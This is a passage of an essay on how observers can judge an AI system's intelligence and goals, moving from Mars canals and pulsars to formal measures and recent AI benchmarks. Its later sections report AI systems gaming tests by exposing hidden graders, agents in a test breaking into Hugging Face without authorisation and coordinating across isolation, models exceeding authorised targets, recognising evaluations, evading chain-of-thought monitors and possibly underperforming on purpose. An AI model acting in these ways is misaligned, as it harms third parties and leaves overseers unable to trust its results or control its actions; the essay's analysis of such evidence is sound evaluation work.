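Percival Lowell's argument about the canals of Mars resembled the one about the gears. The lines he saw were remarkably straight and met at round spots, which he took for oases, and he thought that no natural process would produce such a pattern. Many kinds of creature might also need to move water across a desert. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had thought of natural selection independently of Darwin, objected in 1907 that the water would evaporate on the way, which would have made the canals bad engineering even if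 they existed.

The canals that some observers reported on Mars did not exist. In 1903 the astronomer Edward Maunder and J. E. Evans described an experiment in which schoolboys copied pictures of Mars from various distances. Some boys drew straight lines where the picture had only scattered small marks. In 1909 Eugène Antoniadi observed Mars through a large telescope near Paris and saw irregular patches where others had drawn lines. In 1965 the Mariner 4 spacecraft's photographs of part of the surface showed craters but no canals.

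Lowell's inference would have been fairly reasonable if Mars had really had such a network of lines. But observers saw lines because human eyes tend to join faint, separate details. So before asking how improbable a pattern is, an observer has to make sure it is there, preferably with better instruments and with people who don't know what they are supposed to see.

### The first pulsar signals

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a research student at Cambridge, was examining nearly 30 metres of chart paper a day from a new radio telescope. She noticed some "scruff" that didn't quite look like interference or the compact radio sources the telescope was built to find, and it kept coming from the same patch of sky. Bell Burnell (1979) recalls in *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?* that a faster recording showed evenly spaced pulses, one every 1⅓ seconds. Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, at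 first thought they must be man-made, because the rate seemed far too fast for anything as large as a star.

Unlike the canals, these pulses were real. A second telescope with its own receiver picked them up, which ruled out a fault in the equipment. The source returned to the same position about four minutes earlier each day, as the stars do, so it was unlikely to be a machine on Earth unless other astronomers were running it. Radio waves of different frequencies travel through the thin gas between the stars at slightly different speeds, and the delay between them placed the source well outside the solar system but inside our galaxy.

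The group did not really believe that they had found another civilisation, but they had no proof that the signal was natural. They reasoned that "little green men" would live on a planet, and that as the planet orbited its sun, the pulses would reach Earth slightly closer together at some times and further apart at others. Hewish looked for this variation and found only the effect of the Earth's own motion.

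That was evidence against a transmitter on an orbiting planet, though not against one drifting through space. Just before Christmas, Bell Burnell found a second source in a different part of the sky, pulsing every 1.2 seconds. She thought it very unlikely that two civilisations would signal to the same planet at the same time and on the same improbable frequency. She soon found two more. These discoveries made an artificial origin much less probable before anyone had established the natural cause.

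Bell Burnell later said in a lecture that the source had to be small, because its pulses were short, but also big, because it kept time so accurately. Murray Edwards College's *Careering through Astronomy* gives the now accepted explanation that pulsars are rotating neutron stars, and that we detect a pulse when the star's beam points towards Earth. A neutron star is only about 20 kilometres across but has more mass than the Sun. Physicists had predicted such stars in the 1930s, but nobody had knowingly observed one before pulsars were discovered. Astronomers who judged the signal only by the kinds of star they had already seen would have greatly underestimated the chance that it was natural.

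## Can an observer work out what a system is aiming at?

An observer can judge whether an action succeeded only by comparing the result with a goal. A chess player who loses in ten moves has done badly if the aim was to win, but well if the aim was to let a child win. So anyone applying the test of action must already know what the system is aiming at or work it out from its behaviour.

### When the observer sets the goal

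An observer can avoid this problem by choosing the goal, as an animal trainer does by offering treats. Legg and Hutter (2006) used this idea in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* to build a measure of intelligence for any machine. They condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

In their framework, the agent is the system under test, and it takes turns with an environment. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent replies with an action. The agent always has the goal of collecting as much reward as possible. But one environment may give reward for winning a game and another for solving a puzzle, so the same agent can face any number of tasks. The agent's intelligence is

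Υ(agent) = Σ 2^(−K(environment)) × V(agent, environment)

- Σ means adding up the results for every computable environment, which is any environment that a computer program can produce.
- V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. No environment may give more than 1 in total, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
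- 2^(−K) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.

The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces these four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. An examiner who marks 10 as correct rewards the use of Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to do the same.

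Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 10 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. An all-rounder that earns half the reward in each scores about 0.19. Similarly, Legg and Hutter rate the intelligence of the chess computer Deep Blue as very low because chess is a single, fairly complex environment.

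The measure therefore rewards versatility, as Descartes's second test did. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments.

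### The choice of reference machine

A task that takes one command in one programming language may take a thousand lines in another, so Legg and Hutter measure K on a fixed reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine changes K by at most a constant, which may be large. They listed this dependence on the machine as a weakness, but expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

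In the example with three environments, suppose a second reference machine has a 1-bit program for the specialist's environment, and programs of 11 and 12 bits for the other two. The specialist now scores 0.5 and the all-rounder 0.25, so their ranking has reversed even though neither agent has changed.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that the full measure has this problem in an extreme form. For any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, such as "do nothing", there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. If the reference machine has a very short program for this environment, the environment gets most of the weight, and an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. The paper also showed that AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible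 score on one reference machine, can score close to zero on another.

They regard such machines as unnatural, but no one has satisfactorily defined a natural one. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, attributes this failure to treating intelligence as a property of software alone. A program's success also depends on the hardware that runs it and on the environment, which includes the person who decides whether the program has succeeded.

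An observer can prevent some of this manipulation by choosing the reference machine before seeing any agents. But another observer might choose a different machine in equally good faith and get a different ranking.

### When nobody has set a goal

Outside a test, an observer has no reward signal to measure how well a system is doing. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a universe has no built-in rewards for particular agents, and that a reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that Legg and Hutter's definition takes goals as given, whereas general intelligence starts earlier, with forming or identifying the problems to solve. A scientist's choice of a fruitful question may well show more intelligence than the experiment that answers it. An observer has to work out what a machine chose to pursue before giving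 it credit for such a choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how difficult this is. They split the explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what someone wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes the person's skill, mistakes and biases:

behaviour = planner(reward function)

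The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both of the others from it.

Someone who loses most games of chess may be a poor player who wants to win or a perfect player who wants to lose. More games would help an observer tell which, because the perfect player would try to lose to everybody, while the poor player would sometimes beat a beginner. But the observer can always imagine a third player, who wants to lose but is bad at it and so makes exactly the same moves as the poor player who wants to win. The observer could not tell those two apart from any number of games.

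A world champion who wants to win could play exactly the same moves as someone who wants to lose but always picks the move least likely to bring that about. Reversing both the goal and how the planner responds to it leaves every move unchanged. Any goal fits any behaviour, since a planner might ignore the goal completely. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what a person would do in every situation, so more data about their behaviour would not help identify the goal.

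### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

Nobody would believe in the champion's double, but it is about as simple as the ordinary explanation when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann used this measure, as Legg and Hutter had. Reversing the goal and the planner adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one. The champion may want nothing and merely have certain habits. Or he may want to make exactly the moves he makes, in which case he always gets what he wants. A program for either explanation needs only the champion's habits and a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter, because every explanation has to generate those habits.

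A sensible explanation needs extra information to separate mistakes from preferences. For example, if the explanation is that the champion wants to win but becomes careless when he is ahead, it must also include how careless he becomes. Suppose a program for his habits takes 10,000 bits, an absurd explanation adds 50 and the sensible one adds 500. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, the absurd one is 2⁴⁵⁰ times as probable as the sensible one.

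Armstrong and Mindermann argued, but did not prove, that sensible explanations are always longer. They pointed out that people disagree about what is rational, and that the same person may answer questions differently when their order changes. If behaviour alone determined where preferences end and mistakes begin, we would expect more agreement. Their result also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, so it is subject to a version of the reference-machine problem.

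### Assuming competence

The observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Researchers often assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones and that their errors are random. On this assumption, someone who usually finds the winning move probably wants to win. But the assumption misleads an observer when the errors are systematic. If a player falls into the same trap in every game, the observer may wrongly conclude that the player wants to fall into it.

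The observer may learn more by examining how a system reaches its decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only an unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been playing confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want the money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence.

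If Alice were a program, the observer could look at her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the observer would have to be sure that the variable called "P_win" stands for the probability of winning, so interpreting her actions would depend on interpreting the symbols in her code.

Interpreting actions works like interpreting speech. To work out what a speaker's words mean, an interpreter has to assume that the speaker mostly tells the truth, as the principle of charity requires. Working out what an agent wants requires a similar assumption, that the agent is mostly competent. The machine that always lies about the lamp violates the first assumption in the same way that the champion who wants to lose violates the second.

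The test of action is therefore circular in the same way as the test of assertions, and it has the same remedy. The observer can use some of the machine's behaviour to work out its goal, then judge its competence by what it does on other occasions.

Suppose a robot carries 20 red blocks to a shelf and leaves the blue ones alone. An observer writes down that the robot aims to put red blocks on the shelf, then moves the shelf, hides some blocks and shuts a door. If the robot still succeeds in 18 of 20 new trials, this is evidence of competence.

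### Agents and devices

Some systems have no goal to discover. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed a way to estimate whether a system has one. Like interpretationists, they ask which kind of description better predicts the system's behaviour. A device description gives an output for each input, while an agent description gives a goal and predicts actions that serve it. They treat the two as equally likely at the start, so the odds that the system is an agent equal the ratio of the behaviour's likelihood under the agent description to its likelihood under the device description.

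They tested this on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices reacted only to their own last move and whatever was in front of them. Their agents headed for a balloon but could make mistakes. The results for four of the paths were:

| The triangle's path | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
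| Going straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Taking 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

Orseau and colleagues found that a triangle's inefficient route to a blue balloon was stronger evidence of an agent than its direct route to a magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device description fitted this path better at first, but the agent description fitted much better once they allowed agents to change goals occasionally. The answer depends on which agents and devices the observer considers, and they call the probability that a system is an agent subjective.

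Like Dennett, they place the thermostat on a "knife edge" between device and agent. The device description, "start heating if the temperature is below the setting", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the temperature close to the setting". The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is much easier to describe as an agent. Its goal is simply to win, whereas describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers.

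### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would then look as if it aims to stop the water. Kenton and colleagues also point out that when a system can do only a few things, the device description is already so short that an agent description can't improve on it.

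"Discovering Agents" defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe would not get bigger if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent by this definition.

In their example, a mouse on ice can go left or right to look for cheese, which is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, compared with 30% if it chooses left.

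Suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse goes the way it chooses only 25% of the time. Choosing left now gives the 70% chance. If the mouse learns this over repeated trials and starts to choose left, it was choosing right because of where that choice led.

A thermostat fails the same test. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it. In their view, simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

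This test distinguishes purpose from a lucky fit, but it requires an experiment, and a system may fail because it hasn't detected the change. A system may also pass without much intelligence. An engineer could add a circuit to a thermostat that runs the heater for a minute, checks which way the temperature moves and reverses the switch if necessary. That thermostat would pass, but it could not correct for a broken window. To find general intelligence, an observer would have to make many kinds of change.

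The test also can't distinguish an agent that achieves its goal from one that has the opposite goal and always fails. A thermostat that adapts to every change and keeps the room at 20 °C might, in principle, be trying and failing to avoid 20 °C. The experiment shows that the thermostat's behaviour depends on what happens to the temperature, but the observer can identify its target temperature only by assuming that it is competent.

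### Putting a number on goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measured how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse can see the cheese before choosing a direction.

To test whether the mouse is after the cheese, they construct a prediction for each level of success, from always getting the cheese to never getting it. Each prediction is as random as that level of success allows, which keeps other assumptions about the mouse to a minimum. They then choose the prediction that fits best and calculate

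goal-directedness = average ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 ÷ number of possible actions)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%. The average is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

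A thermostat scores as high as the perfect mouse by the same calculation. Suppose the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and the thermostat always sets the heater correctly. The goal of keeping the room at 20 °C predicts every action, so the thermostat scores 0.69. The score is therefore a poor measure of intelligence, though MacDermott and colleagues did not design it as one.

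A miswired thermostat that heats a room only when the room is too warm also scores 0.69, because a system that always defeats a goal is as predictable as one that always achieves it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that such scores could instead be negative.

The maximum score rises with the number of decisions. Ten separate choices between two actions would allow a score of up to 6.9, so an observer can't conclude that one system is more purposeful than another by comparing their scores on tasks of different sizes.

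When the goal is unknown, the method searches a set of possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. This could help someone who suspects that a video recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but doesn't know in what way. But as with the heap of rubble, the observer has to exclude goals made to fit the behaviour, or any system with completely fixed behaviour will get the maximum score.

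*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition on conceptual and technical grounds. It also considers looking for goals in a model's internal states, but finds that this approach has trouble separating systems with goals from those without. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of interacting agents.

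The conclusion is reasonable if "objectively" means without choosing which goals and descriptions to compare, since all these methods require that choice. But after observers have chosen, new behaviour can still prove them wrong. For example, someone who thinks the mouse wants cheese expects it to turn left when the cheese is on the left, but it might turn right.

### Finding a language model's goal

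Kenton and colleagues hold that a system trained by rewards is generally not an agent after training, because its rule for choosing actions is then fixed. A deployed language model usually has fixed numerical settings too, but a user can tell it in words that its actions now have different effects, which nobody can do with an ordinary thermostat.

Suppose a model manages someone's files, and the user warns it that the "archive" and "delete" commands have changed places. If the model swaps the commands, it passes one round of the causal test. If it still uses "archive" for files the user wants to keep, it may have misunderstood the warning, or it may not be aiming to keep them. The same ambiguity arises with the losing chess player, and with any task at which a model fails.

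Smolin and Wilder mostly avoided this ambiguity in their study of models' beliefs by stating the goal in the prompt. That works if the model adopts the goal, but to find out what else it might be aiming at, an observer needs situations where the possible goals conflict. A model that swaps the commands may be trying to preserve the files or to do what the user wants, and both goals would lead to the same action until the user asks it to delete something. If the model understands that request and can carry it out, its response will be evidence against one of these goals.

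## What do tests of action show about AI systems?

Researchers who test AI systems by their actions usually choose the goal themselves, so they don't have to infer it from behaviour. They still have to decide what counts as reaching the goal and which tools the system may use, and both decisions can greatly change a score.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of general intelligence. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has up to five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a square (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody tells the player what the keys do, how the objects behave or what counts as winning. The examiners tell an AI system only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to work out the goal itself.

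The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas, for example that objects persist, fall and block one another, and that some of them pursue goals. Each game must also differ from existing video games and from the others in the collection. After the easy opening levels, a player who presses keys at random should almost never succeed.

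The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private because it believes that models had trained on material much like its two earlier benchmarks. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on one of those benchmarks, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's colour code, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the examiners had not mentioned the code.

A system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who are also new to the game. Ten members of the public tried each game. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the players who completed it. The system then scores

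level score = (baseline actions ÷ system's actions)²

A system's score is the baseline number of actions divided by the number it takes, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores 25%. Without squaring, it would score 50%, which the designers thought too generous. A system that beats the baseline gets a small bonus. To save money, the examiners stop a system once it has taken five times as many actions as the median human player, so it fails even if it would have succeeded with more actions.

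Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth is worth 5/15. A system that completes only the first three levels, using twice the baseline number of actions, scores 25% of 6/15, or 10%. If it had matched the baseline on those levels, it would have scored 40%.

When the benchmark came out, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%. The best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. A system could get about 0.5% by completing only the first level in four of the test set's 55 games, if it did so as efficiently as a person.

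The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people finished each game, not that a typical person could finish them all.

### The model or the model with its tools

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the same 55 games, depending on its harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what information carries over between moves.

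ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize tried both with several settings for how much the model reasons:

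| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The article also corrects a comparison that many outlets, including TNW, had printed between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score.

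OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its conversations were condensed.

The human players could remember what they were thinking a move earlier. With only their written notes, many would have played worse, but nobody would have concluded they had become less intelligent. So the adapter arguably makes the comparison between Astra and people fairer. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions.

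A harness is more misleading when its designers put their own strategies into it. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the others. On a variant of one of these games, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the same model scored 0% with and without the harness. The researchers' strategy happened to suit the first game, so they deserve much of the credit for that score. The two settings in OpenAI's adapter contain no strategy for any particular game, so Astra's 99.9% is much better evidence about Astra.

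ARC Prize tried a third harness, in which Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the guards would go. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, since the human players had no computer to program. But Astra wrote the programs itself, and we would give a person credit for doing that.

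With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games. However, the score counts only moves, so the time a system spends thinking between them doesn't affect it. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. By Yudkowsky's standard of efficiency, which includes time and materials, Astra's advantage is much less clear.

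When Astra was launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later decide that AGI was created at about that time, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and points out that its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people deal with. Still, Astra worked out the rules of dozens of private games by playing them, which shows that language models can do more than repeat solutions from their training text.

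### How long a task can a system finish?

The games take people about 20 minutes at most. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses tasks that can take an expert many hours, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then gives each model six attempts at every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long the task takes a person.

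The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this predicted chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean the model works for two hours, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does it mean the model can do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

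The parts of a long task also have to depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. METR's typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program in which each repair reveals another fault.

METR warned in May 2026 that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Suppose, for example, that a model succeeds at 95% of one-hour tasks and 80% of eight-hour tasks, and that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. Its horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time, would then be about 51 hours. If it had succeeded at 85% of the eight-hour tasks instead, its horizon would be about 158 hours. A difference of one in twenty eight-hour tasks would triple the horizon, and only testing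 on longer tasks could show which figure was right. METR (2026) had acknowledged in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models solved more of its tasks. Correcting one statistical mistake had just lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR added longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Recent models, including Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report in The Information cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The length of task that the best models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

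Some of the new tasks also require judgement and have no answer a computer could check. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can mark each attempt, but this is harder with research ideas, whose value may take years to become clear.

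Horizons also vary between kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involved using a computer by looking at its screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Models have since become much better at using computers, but a horizon measured on software tasks is still weak evidence of the breadth that Descartes wanted to test.

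The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the published horizons are misleading even for research work. He compares them with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the systems can reliably complete only much shorter tasks in that setting. He blames benchmark design, because tasks that a computer can mark tend to be tidier than real ones. METR has made a similar point about its own tasks, and found that models do worse on messy work.

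### Reaching the score without doing the task

A program that marks attempts automatically can check only whether the system reached the required result. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often reached it by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some attempts, Sol's submission included code designed to reveal the hidden tests that METR would use to mark it. In another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

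METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on what it does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Counting the cheating as success gives Sol credit for software it never wrote. Counting it as failure may be too harsh, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the work properly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

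Cheating can take skill, though it may not be the skill being tested. An observer who wants to know whether Sol can write software should not count the cheating, but one looking for any sign of intelligence has some reason to. The observer also can't be sure what Sol's goal was. These attempts failed if the goal was to do the task, but succeeded until METR noticed if the goal was a high score.

METR suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so clearer rules might lower the rate. METR also had to submit its report to OpenAI for review before publication. It says the review did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI could have blocked any that depended on confidential information.

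### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index is harder to pass with a hidden answer, because people judge the finished work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had done for paying clients, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects total over 6,000 hours of professional work in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000. An AI system receives the client's brief and files, and succeeds if the judges consider its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

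When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 the record was 15.8%, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports. On 10 November it stood at 41.3%, or 99 projects, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*. The leading systems were:

| System | Projects completed to a professional standard |
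|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| Gemini Argon 4 | 17.1% |

Astra therefore failed at about four out of five of these projects, although it scored almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Its skill at working out unfamiliar rules did not carry over to producing work that a client would accept. The best systems did well at making sound effects, logos and reports, but badly at projects in which many files have to be consistent with each other, such as a model of a house that has to look right from every side.

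Some of the improvement up to July came from better harnesses. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models a computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second AI agent to criticise the first one's work, because the systems tended to overrate their own work.

Human judges are expensive, so the center tried replacing them with an AI system. It adjusted this automated judge until it agreed with people about the overall success rate of earlier models, then applied it to new ones. The automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people passed 6.25%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator instead of a picture of its own 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model to discover this, and automated judges are often bad at using the necessary software.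 The automated judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order.

The center found that time horizons do not work for these projects, because systems were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken people longer. In July they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they could finish in minutes some digital art that would have taken a person hours. So how hard a job is for a person may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, at least outside programming.

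The index also leaves out much of what freelancers do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that a machine could take over a whole profession. The machine doesn't have to find clients, work out what they really want or keep a project going for months. These omissions matter for general intelligence too, since deciding what needs doing is often the hardest part of a job.

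### "Assuming we survive the process"

The commenter who proposed recognising intelligence by watching a machine rearrange the universe added "assuming we survive the process". A much smaller version of this problem occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Neither company had authorised the break-in.

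METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test scored them.

The agents' break-in at Hugging Face is in one way stronger evidence of competence than most benchmark results, because nobody had designed the defences as a puzzle with a solution and the agents had to cope with whatever they found. They also coordinated their work without anyone having arranged it. But the break-in shows skill only at hacking and cooperation, and the test was already meant to measure hacking.

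The evidence came from an attack on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. A false answer in a quiz usually harms nobody because the examiner can discard it, but an action on a real system has already had its effect by the time an observer can judge it. In this case, the observers were not watching closely. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its incident report and Fortune's coverage in August and September.

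An observer can reduce this risk by confining the system to a simulation, or by using games such as those in ARC-AGI-3. But the agents in the July test were also supposed to be confined, and a more capable system is more likely to escape. The systems whose actions would be most informative are therefore also the most dangerous to test by letting them act.

### When a system recognises a test

In response to the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will exceed its authority when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

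That is a large improvement if Astra behaves the same way outside the test. But suppose a model exceeds its authority in 20% of real tasks and never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 95% of tests, examiners will see it misbehave in only 1% of them, and may well see no misbehaviour in a short series of trials.

This possibility is realistic. METR observed that Sol often reasoned about its evaluation environment. OpenAI found that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had, as the blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. These findings make Astra's perfect record weaker evidence, though they don't prove that the record was an act.

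When a model recognises that it is being tested, this affects evidence of good conduct more than evidence of ability. A model that recognises ARC-AGI-3 still has to work out the rules to get a high score. It could deliberately score low, however, as an intelligent liar could in a test of assertions. thezvi worries about this because GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, although a small drop could have many other causes.

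METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the models might have learned to hide it. METR holds that the usual pre-release tests cannot rule this out, and that investigators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

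## Could a system pass both tests without general intelligence, or have it and fail both?

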